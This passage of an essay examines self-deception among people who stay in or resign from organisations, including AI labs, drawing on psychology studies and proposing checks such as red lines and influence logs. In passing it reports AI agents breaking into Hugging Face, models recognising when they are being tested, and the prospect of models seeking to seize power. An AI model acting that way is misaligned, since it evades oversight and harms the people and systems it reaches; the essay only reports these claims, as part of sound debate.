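These are among the best-known departures, and publicity is a poor basis for choosing a sample. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Yet of the three, Coxon had the least experience of trying to make his company safer.

People with influence also have more reason to stay, so those who leave will tend to have had less of it, and one can infer little from them about everyone else. By Kokotajlo's figures, 14 of the original 30 safety staff had left OpenAI. Even if all 14 said that they had changed nothing, the share of the 30 without influence could be anything from 47 to 100 per cent, depending on the 16 who remained. Only a few of the 14 have said anything in public about their influence.

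Some former employees could not speak freely while OpenAI's exit agreement was in force. Ordinary confidentiality still applies to everyone and hides the evidence that would establish what an insider achieved, such as the advice she gave and what her superiors did with it. Sharma wrote two internal documents at Anthropic about the pressures he mentions, one on making the company more transparent and accountable to its own staff. He says he would like to share them but is bound by confidentiality agreements.

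## Are those who resign freer of self-deception?

Resigning removes some temptations to self-deception, such as the salary, but creates others. An official who resigns wants to believe that she left for a good reason and gave up nothing that mattered, just as one who stays wants to believe that her presence does good.

### Taking credit and shifting blame

Self-serving attribution means crediting oneself for successes and blaming circumstances for failures. An official who wins an argument may credit her own persuasiveness and so expect to win again. If she loses the next one, she may blame the minister's bad mood.

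*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) combined 266 studies of this habit. On average, explanations of good events were more flattering than explanations of bad ones by 0.96 standard deviations. This is a large effect: a randomly chosen explanation of a success will be more flattering than one of a failure about three times in four. The bias was larger in American samples (1.05) than in Asian ones (0.30), and smallest among people with depression (0.21). These studies predate the large replication projects, so the true effect may be smaller. Some of it may also reflect people's honest expectations rather than their wishes.

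There is no obvious reason to think that people who resign deceive themselves less. They may credit their conscience for the resignation and blame the organisation for everything that went wrong before it. Campbell and Sedikides (1999), in *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, found that this kind of bias grows when something threatens a person's view of herself. Losing a long fight at work is such a threat, and people often resign just after losing one.

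Suppose the ministry passes the trade official over for promotion in January, and she resigns in March over a sale of missiles. She may sincerely say that she left because of the missiles. If she had signed similar sales while she still hoped for the promotion, there would be reason to doubt that explanation. But a career setback and a principled reason for leaving can be hard to separate. OpenAI gave Jan Leike's team a small fraction of the computing power it had promised, which was both a blow to his career and good evidence of the company's priorities.

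Many people who leave have no grudge to disguise. In a study described by Newswise, people who had recently quit their jobs were as likely to be satisfied with their former employer as dissatisfied, and their new starting salaries were about the same as their old pay.

### Becoming an ex

In *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Ebaugh, herself a former nun, drew on interviews with 185 people who had left roles that had defined them, including former doctors, police officers, convicts and nuns. She found that they typically began to have doubts, looked for alternatives, reached a turning point and then built a new identity as an "ex".

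The turning point both prompts people to leave and helps them justify leaving. Breese and Feltey (1996), in *Role Exit from Home to Homeless*, explain that it becomes central to showing why the old role was impossible. Resignation letters often name such an event. But *Organizational exit dynamics in times of turbulence*, a dissertation, found that people leave because of many things they notice over time rather than one last straw. People who resign may therefore overstate how much the event in their letter influenced their decision.

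Breese and Feltey interviewed 102 women in homeless shelters and a transitional housing programme, and found a different order, in which the turning point, often an eviction, came before the doubts. That suggests a rough check on the reasons someone gives for resigning. If the official had put her doubts about arms sales in writing before she lost the promotion, she can't have invented them to explain her departure, but she may have if nobody heard of them until afterwards. The check is unfair to people in the effectiveness trap, who had doubts all along and hid them.

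Ebaugh's evidence has a similar weakness, because her subjects were looking back on exits they had already learned to explain. She also can't say how many people had the same doubts and stayed.

An ex-official can become as attached to her new identity as she was to the old one. If her friends and speaking invitations come from having resigned on principle, she has a strong reason to keep believing she was right. *Leaving ideological groups behind* drew on interviews with 27 former members of groups such as cults, motorcycle clubs and special forces units. It found that they had come to see their group as inconsistent with who they were, and that they left partly to protect their idea of themselves.

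An old role can also keep some influence over people after they leave it. Simi et al. note that Ebaugh called this a "hangover identity". Robert McNamara may be an example, since he kept protecting Johnson's administration with his silence for years after he left it.

### How memory treats the old job

Mather, Shafir and Johnson, in *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), asked students to choose between two imaginary job candidates, each with four good features and four bad ones. Five minutes later, the students had to match each feature to a candidate. They tended to credit the candidate they had chosen with good features that belonged to the other. The same happened with blind dates and roommates, and the average bias towards the chosen option ranged from 0.22 to 0.44 standard deviations. Students asked to reject a roommate instead of choosing one also showed the bias, which is relevant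 here because resigning is a kind of rejection.

The students mostly distorted good features and were much less likely to add faults to the option they had turned down. On this evidence, someone who resigns is more likely to exaggerate the merits of leaving than to invent faults in her employer. Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017) reviewed the later research in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*. They found solid evidence that people assign features to the wrong option, but weaker evidence that they distort facts or forget them selectively. The experiments mostly tested memory within two days, so they may be a poor guide to what people remember of a job years later.

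People who are pushed out may not have this bias, since *Remembering chosen and assigned options* reports none when the experimenters had assigned the option. But Henkel and Mather, in *Memory attributions for choices*, found that memory favours the option people believe they chose, even when the experimenters have misled them about which it was. An employee who resigned partly under pressure could therefore start to remember the job as someone who left freely would, after telling the story that way often enough.

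The closest test of whether people remember what they left as worse than it was comes from research on romantic relationships. In *Ex-appraisal bias*, Smyth, Peetz and Capaldi (2020) asked 184 people to rate their relationship and contacted them again four months later, when about a quarter had broken up. Those who had broken up remembered the relationship as worse than they had rated it at the time. Those who were still together made the same mistake, but it was only a third as large. They also thought their relationship had improved, although their ratings had not. An insider who stays could easily do the same with her ministry, remembering it as worse than it was and concluding that it is getting better while she is there.

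Smyth writes in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that nobody knows whether the earlier rating of a relationship was the accurate one, because people may see a relationship too favourably while they are in it. The same uncertainty applies to jobs. According to Revelio Labs' *What Employees Say After Their Exit Interview*, former employees rate employers lower than current employees do in every category. Some of the gap may come from memory, but unhappy people are also more likely to leave, and current employees may be afraid to say what they think.

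### A clean conscience and a hopeful forecast

An official who resigns feels immediate relief at no longer signing licences, but the loss of her influence is harder to see. In the earlier example, after twelve years in the job, she did a net 0.2 units of good a year by staying. If she leaves, her conscience is cleaner, but the people she was protecting are slightly worse off. She deceives herself only if she insists, against the evidence, that her leaving did them no harm.

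A wish to avoid embarrassment can look like conscience too. *Why Do People Leave and Disidentify With Groups?* describes an experiment in which people who believed their group had failed a task were less willing to wear its badge. Some employees of a disgraced company probably leave for a similar reason.

Leaving does give the official a chance to see how the ministry decides without her. If refusals collapse after she goes, she had influence. But she could detect only a large effect this way. If she had raised the refusal rate from 6 to 40 per cent, two or three years of decisions each from before and after her departure would probably show it. To detect a rise from 6 to 10 per cent, she would need about 700 decisions from each period, which would take 70 years at ten a year. She may also not want to look, because the more influence she turns out to have had, the worse her decision to leave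 will seem.

Someone who resigns can also expect too much from the resignation. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic spread very widely, but many earlier warnings like it had not. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks timing helped, because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face and people were already anxious about jobs and data centres.

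Suppose one public resignation in 40 gets wide attention, and such attention changes a company's course one time in 20. The chance that a given resignation changes the company's course this way is then one in 800. Someone who pictures herself as the next Coxon assumes she will get the attention, so she will put her chance at one in 20, which is 40 times too high. A one-in-800 chance might still be worth taking if enough is at stake.

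### What did Coxon's shares prove?

Economists call an act a costly signal if it requires a sacrifice that people who were bluffing would usually not make. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any shares vest, and he left after four. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably received their stock.

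Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but they probably gave him more reason to keep quiet than to speak. Bad news about Anthropic could help OpenAI, its main rival, but he had accused both companies, and strict regulation would lower OpenAI's value too. Holding those shares may also have made it easier for him to give up his Anthropic shares.

Suppose that 70 per cent of people who resign over safety mean what they say, and the rest mainly want attention or a better job. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the sincere ones would give up shares by leaving two months before they vest, but only 5 per cent of the others would. The probability that someone who gives up shares this way is sincere is then 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.015), or about 95 per cent.

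We can't use the same calculation to tell whether he is right about AI. A convinced researcher will give up her shares just as readily whether she is right or wrong. People who deceive themselves are sincere, so a test of sincerity won't reveal self-deception.

A sacrifice may still be weak evidence of careful judgement, because what Coxon stood to lose gave him a reason to check his view before he acted on it. Afterwards the incentive changes, because someone who has given up a fortune for a belief would find it painful to learn that it was mistaken. Charles Laughead, who lost his job over his beliefs about flying saucers, might have found this painful too.

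### A warning without a plan

Coxon's critics objected that he had frightened people without telling them what to do. Forlini complains that he named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no leader who should go. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing about the companies that wasn't already public.

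Coxon's lack of a plan is not a good reason to dismiss him. People should report a danger even if they don't know how to fix it, and whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on whether Coxon knows the remedy. According to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, the company had no plan yet either, so it seems a lot to expect one from a man who worked on pretraining. Coxon did ask other researchers to stop telling themselves "it's happening anyway" and to "call for different conditions" instead.

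The lack of evidence is a better criticism, because it leaves readers with little but Coxon's word. Confidentiality may explain some of this. But he was mostly predicting what competition would lead to, and there may have been no misconduct to document. He was more specific with Axios, saying that models now know when they are being tested and that this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Outside researchers can check a claim like that on released models.

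Forlini thinks that if Coxon had given more details, some change might already have followed. She also allows that a warning with few details may make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they won't feel they have to prove everything first. But a vague warning is hard for Coxon himself to learn from. He said only that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, so he could reach 2030 safely and still think he had been right.

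### Who is left behind?

If the most worried people leave first, as Hirschman saw in public schools, the next person to object will have fewer allies. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers are very worried, and half of those 30 leave but only a tenth of the other 70 do, the very worried share falls from 30 to 19 per cent (15 of the remaining 78).

There is some evidence that this has happened in AI. OpenAI lost Anthropic's founders and later, by Daniel Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of its long-term safety staff. But departures alone don't show what the remaining staff think, especially at a company that is hiring quickly.

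Some evidence points the other way. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Coxon's resignation prompted Hubinger, who kept his job, to speak up the same night. The people in the study that Newswise describes weren't especially dissatisfied, although being unhappy at work is not the same as fearing what the work will lead to.

People who stay despite doubts don't always convince themselves that staying was right. *When Staying Is Dissatisfying* reports two studies of Belgian employees, in which those who had thought about leaving but stayed were less satisfied with their careers later.

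Nobody seems to have measured how departures change opinion inside an AI company. A yearly anonymous survey would show whether the share of worried staff was falling, but the company would also have to work out how many had left and how many had changed their minds. For someone deciding whether to leave, a lot depends on how many colleagues agree with her. If she is one of 30 worried researchers, the others can keep objecting, but if she is the only one who objects in a particular meeting, nobody will object there after she leaves.

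### Comparing the evidence

People can have a motive for believing something that is also correct. It is often partly true that insiders who stay are protecting their salaries and that those who leave are protecting their self-respect, but this isn't enough to dismiss what either group says. If it were, we would have to rely on outsiders, who know much less and have motives of their own.

It is more useful to ask what evidence each person has. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI was using people's shares to keep them quiet, and the company's paperwork confirmed it. James Comey's claim that the threat of resignations influenced President Bush is strong because Bush, who had no wish to flatter Comey, said much the same. George Ball may have been right that he slowed the war, and Coxon may be right that racing will end in disaster, but neither could point to comparable evidence.

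People are also more believable when they say something that hurts their own case. Coxon would have had a better story if he had caught Anthropic cutting corners, but he said he had not. Hubinger would have had a better reason for staying if Anthropic had a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he said it did not. Those are probably the most reliable things either of them said, and they don't contradict each other.

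## Which checks have insiders used, and do they work?

People who know that a job may bias them can take precautions before they start. Joe Carlsmith took several in November 2025, when he left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and published a long explanation of his decision. Psychologists have tested some similar precautions, but mostly on students in sessions of about an hour, with little at stake.

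### Carlsmith's precautions

Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it writing about the dangers of advanced AI, so his views were on record before Anthropic paid him. When he announced that he was joining Anthropic, he repeated the views that fit worst with his new job. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thought that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

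Anyone can compare what he says later with what he said then, which could show that he had changed his mind but not whether he had good reason to. He declined to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', which seems right, since a person who promises that can't learn anything from the job. He also reduced the credibility he lends Anthropic by saying how little of its conduct he was endorsing.

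He negotiated his freedom to write before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He thought social pressure, confidential information and lack of time might still keep him quiet, even if no one forbade him to write. If he couldn't do roughly as much public writing as he wanted, he would treat that as "a strong reason to leave". This is a good condition because he can count his essays, but he might also come to want to write less, and then writing less wouldn't meet the condition.

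His other precautions are vaguer. He planned to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave or withstand a collapse in Anthropic's shares. He also planned to try to stay in contact with people who see AI differently, but he named no people and no schedule, so he could easily let this lapse without noticing. If he concluded that the job was a mistake, he hoped to "simply admit that I messed up, and to leave". That would protect him against pride, but self-deception would stop him from reaching the conclusion at all.

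Carlsmith also imagined the AI industry with and without Anthropic. He felt worse about the version without it, but noted that one has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was wary of any argument for joining that relied on the company doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

### Should safety staff hold shares?

Carlsmith did not refuse Anthropic's shares, and a reader objected in the comments. The reader thought that, as a basic precaution, anyone whose work might show that a model is unsafe should not stand to lose a huge sum by saying so.

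An Anthropic employee who held shares in the company said they made almost no difference, and that their value never seemed to come to mind when the employee argued internally for measures that would hurt the company commercially. The employee worried more about other biases, such as having a secure, prestigious job and enjoying being in the know. Someone else answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. Research on the bias blind spot supports that answer. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to trust the employee's own account.

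Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. Shares could bias his judgement, and could also tempt an employee who knows what is best for the world to choose what is best for shareholders instead. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He wanted the money partly to give away and partly for security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He was also unsure what the general rule should be. If only safety staff gave up their shares, they would earn far less than the people making models more capable, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid work. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash.

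He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better. By then he will know more, but he will also have more to lose as the shares vest, and they may have biased his judgement. An insider in his position could at least write down, when accepting the shares, what would make him give them up.

Pledging shares to charity removes the selfish motive but leaves the conflict of interest in place. One commenter had made a legally binding pledge of half of their shares. Another said that Anthropic matches early employees' gifts three to one, on up to half of their shares. At that rate, a pledge of shares worth $1 million brings charities $4 million, and if the share price halves, the charities lose $2 million. An employee who cares about those charities may want a high share price even more than one who plans to spend the money on themselves.

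The commenters also disagreed about how owning shares affects an employee's credibility. A shareholder's warning can be more credible because the shareholder could lose money by giving it. One commenter doubted that this would persuade the public, because many people already believe that companies talk about extinction to promote their products. It may be more persuasive to colleagues, who know that the speaker's shares will fall along with their own.

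Another argument in the thread was that having friends and colleagues who all believe in a company probably distorts a person's judgement more than owning shares does. That may well be true, but it is a reason to guard against both. The case for refusing shares is strongest for the few employees whose judgement could delay a release, and Carlsmith's critics suspected he might become one of them.

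### Judging first and learning the price later

Some people will pay to protect their judgement from their own interests. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023), online participants advised a client on which of two products to choose. Product A gave the client a 60 per cent chance of winning $2. Product B gave either an 80 or a 40 per cent chance, and the adviser saw a clue about which it was. She also learned which product would earn her a 15-cent commission.

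When the clue favoured one product and the commission the other, 79 per cent of advisers who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw the clue first. That gap is a rough estimate from 213 people, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 28 percentage points. Showing the clue and the commission together worked no better than showing the commission first.

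In further experiments the advisers could choose the order. Thirty per cent chose to see the clue first even when it cost them a third of the commission, and 41 per cent chose to see the commission first when that cost the same. Advisers who wanted to see the clue first tended to be less selfish in a separate task. But when the experimenters overrode some of their choices at random, those who had to see the commission first were 9 percentage points more likely to give self-serving advice than those who saw the clue first.

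An insider can't forget her salary, but she can sometimes make a judgment before she knows what she stands to lose by it. A trade official could assess an arms sale before finding out how much the minister wants it. A safety researcher could write down which test results would indicate too much danger before learning which product launch depends on them. Carlsmith did something similar by working out his views on AI before he had a job at an AI company.

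This check only reduces the bias, since most advisers who saw the clue first still recommended the product they were paid to recommend. The stakes were also tiny, at 15 cents. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found no clear change when they multiplied them by ten or a hundred, but even $15 is far less than the value of a researcher's shares.

### Having to explain yourself

Many organisations try to improve decisions by making people answer for them. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed many studies of this approach and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse.

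The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. An official who knows what her audience thinks can just agree with it, and one who has already committed herself will put her effort into excuses. An official in neither position is more likely to look for the holes in her own argument before somebody else finds them.

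Insiders who overrate their influence might lower their estimate if they had to defend it to a stranger. An experiment on self-assessment found a similar effect. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues had 77 students write a short essay on whether the United States should explore Mars and then grade it themselves. On a nine-point scale, students who expected to defend their grades to an expert they had never met gave themselves 6.31 on average, compared with 6.82 for those who believed their grades were anonymous. The difference was small, though, and the students who gave lower grades may only have been acting modest, without thinking any less of their essays.

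Accountability may work less well in real organisations than in experiments. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that participants in most of these experiments didn't know what their evaluators considered a good way to decide, so they had to think it through. In a ministry everyone knows which procedure counts as careful, and an official can follow it without much thought. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability can lead managers to emphasise whatever information is acceptable to the people they answer to. In a chapter on intelligence agencies for the National Academies, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers note that some kinds of accountability may change only what analysts say they think.

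An insider therefore gains little from explaining why she stayed to colleagues who also stayed. She knows what they think, and most of them need the same justification.

### Arguing the other side

An easier check is to imagine that the evidence had come out the other way. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same research on whether it deters murder. People usually find studies that agree with them more convincing. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased didn't help, but they were less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result.

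An official can check her own record by asking what she would have concluded if a decision had gone the other way. Suppose she takes a minister's refusal of a licence as proof of her influence. If she would have said that he "wasn't ready" had he granted it, then neither outcome could have been evidence against her influence. The weakness of this check is that she has to remember to use it, and she is least likely to do so when she feels sure.

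An insider could also have someone else argue the other side, but it matters whether that person really disagrees. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared people who faced a real dissenter with people who faced a devil's advocate, someone given the role of arguing against the group. The real dissenter prompted more original thinking, while the devil's advocate tended to leave people thinking up further support for what they already believed. One explanation is that people take an argument more seriously when the person making it is risking something.

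If that holds outside the laboratory, Lyndon Johnson may have weakened George Ball's arguments by calling him the devil's advocate, even though Ball believed them. It would also mean that an insider who wants to test her reasons for staying should talk to someone who actually thinks she ought to leave, because a friend who only plays that part will probably make her more confident.

### Red lines and the case against fixed thresholds

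An insider who has named a red line has said in advance what would make her refuse or leave. The closest experimental evidence comes from work on escalation of commitment. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to stop putting money into a losing project, and three worked best:

- setting a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it
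- making a bad result less threatening to the person who had chosen the project
- judging people on how they decided, and not on how things turned out

Accountability now looks doubtful as a check. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a 2021 replication by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and others, who found no such effect and then tried again with a stronger version of the procedure. This doesn't count against minimum targets, which they didn't test, but the evidence for those is thin too.

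The wording of a red line may matter. In *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007), 183 people in Hamburg chose a strategy for a general knowledge test and explained their choice in writing. Before starting, some repeated a resolution to themselves. Everyone later heard that they had done fairly badly on the first half, but by then some had seen their scores improve and others had seen them get worse. The table shows the percentage who dropped their strategy.

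| Resolution | Scores getting worse | Scores improving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 |
| Use only the best strategy | 39 | 36 |
| The same, and switch after disappointing feedback | 58 | 57 |
| The same, and think after disappointing feedback | 70 | 35 |

A general resolution to do the right thing had almost no effect, which is bad news for insiders who rely on one. People who had resolved to switch did so more often, whatever had happened since, while those who had resolved to think took recent results into account. Each group had only about 23 people, so the exact percentages mean little. The scores were also fake and didn't depend on the strategy used, so the experiment shows what makes people willing to give something up but not whether they were right to.

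An insider who resolves to leave if a certain thing happens may leave when she shouldn't. If she resolves only to reconsider at that point, a little good news may persuade her to stay. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, worries about the first mistake. In an interview, Rob Wiblin asked him what level of AI capability should make Anthropic halt development. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky answered that no capability threshold could settle whether to halt.

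He argued that a very capable model might be safe if there were strong evidence that it wasn't trying to seize power. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to help build it. The hard cases are those where a model might be able to take over and might want to, but nobody is sure. In those cases, he thought the main question was what a pause would achieve. It might persuade governments to regulate and other companies to stop, or everyone might laugh and carry on. He would ask policy staff and people at other companies which was more likely. He didn't think he could "draw a line in the sand" based on a test.

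He is right that capability alone is a poor measure of danger, and that a company that stops at the wrong moment may waste its one chance to be taken seriously. But his alternative postpones the most important judgement until the company would lose the most by stopping. That judgement is about what would happen otherwise, which is where people can most easily deceive themselves. The people he would consult mostly work for companies that would rather continue.

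Individuals have less reason than companies to avoid fixed lines, since one researcher who leaves a few months too early does limited damage. An insider can also combine the two kinds of resolution. She might decide that if a certain event happens, she will resign within a month unless a person she has already chosen from outside the organisation persuades her that the case is an exception. The event still forces a decision, but she can take new facts into account.

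### An influence log

An insider can check her memory of her own influence by keeping a log. Before each dispute is settled, she writes down how likely the cautious outcome would be if she said nothing. She then objects as usual and records what happens.

Suppose she does this for 12 disputes, and her estimates are 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40, 50, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent. They add up to 500 per cent, so she expected five cautious outcomes without her. Six occur, which suggests that her objections changed about one decision. At the end of the year, she remembers causing four of the six. But if she had changed four decisions, there should have been about nine cautious outcomes.

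Twelve disputes are too few to prove much. If her estimates were exactly right and she had no influence, she would still see six or more cautious outcomes 37 per cent of the time. If she changed one decision in 12, she would need around 116 disputes to distinguish her effect from chance, which would take almost ten years.

A more serious problem is that her estimates are guesses. If each one is 10 percentage points too low, the true total is 6.2 and she changed nothing. If each is 10 points too high, the total is 3.8 and she changed about two. Wanting to matter would tempt her to guess low, since lower estimates make her appear to achieve more. She can test for this by making forecasts for disputes she stays out of. If she expects six cautious outcomes in 20 of those disputes and there are nine, her forecasts are too low and she should raise her other estimates.

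The log also misses some influence, since a minister may drop a bad proposal before it reaches her because he knows she would object. And the log treats all 12 disputes alike, although one may matter more than the other 11 together. Even so, a rough log is better than memory, because she can't change what she wrote in March after seeing the result in June.

### A protocol for staying

An insider could combine the most promising of these checks into four commitments that she makes before she needs them. No one has tested the four in combination.

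| Commitment | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Written red lines | Minimum targets and specific if-then plans helped people change course in small experiments | Which events to choose |
| A review date | Efforts to resist bias tend to fade | How often, and when |
| An outside reader who can say "leave" | People judge more carefully if they expect to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know | Giving that person the final word |
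| Savings | Almost nothing direct; making a bad result less threatening helped in one experiment | The amount, and whether it works |

Her red lines should describe events that a stranger could recognise. Clare Short could see that the assurances she had been given were broken because they were fairly definite. "If the ministry sells missiles to a country after its own lawyers advise against it" is specific enough to use, unlike "if things get much worse". She should date the list and keep every old version, because limits can move gradually without anyone deciding to move them. A red line can still fail if the ministry goes right up to it without crossing it.

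One check is a fixed review date, which makes the insider reconsider her position even when nothing dramatic has happened. Roddel (2021), in *Does accountability always work?*, reports on University of Notre Dame research into why even well-meaning organisations find it hard to keep suppressing bias from one decision to the next. A review every six months seems reasonable, outside the weeks before a bonus or vesting date. She could bring the influence log, but shouldn't rely on it alone. If she resolved to leave whenever 24 disputes showed no gain, she would have about a one in four chance of leaving even if she was changing one decision in 12.

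**An outside reader** should be somebody the insider respects who doesn't work for the organisation, doesn't depend on her, and hasn't told her whether she should stay. She promises in advance to leave if this person says so. The reader should hear her case before she has made up her mind, and ask questions in a friendly way, since Patil and colleagues note that changing a word or two can turn a request for an explanation into an interrogation. Confidentiality is the main obstacle. An official can't show the reader secret files, but she can often share her red lines and the totals from her log, and say whether a line has been crossed. She might also choose someone lenient without realising it, and nobody can force her to keep her promise, though telling a few other people about it could make it harder to break.

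An insider who spends £3,000 a month and would need nine months to find another job needs £27,000 in savings, not counting unvested shares. If she saves £900 a month, that will take two and a half years. Until then she may hesitate to leave even when her reader tells her to, so she should start saving when she takes the job.
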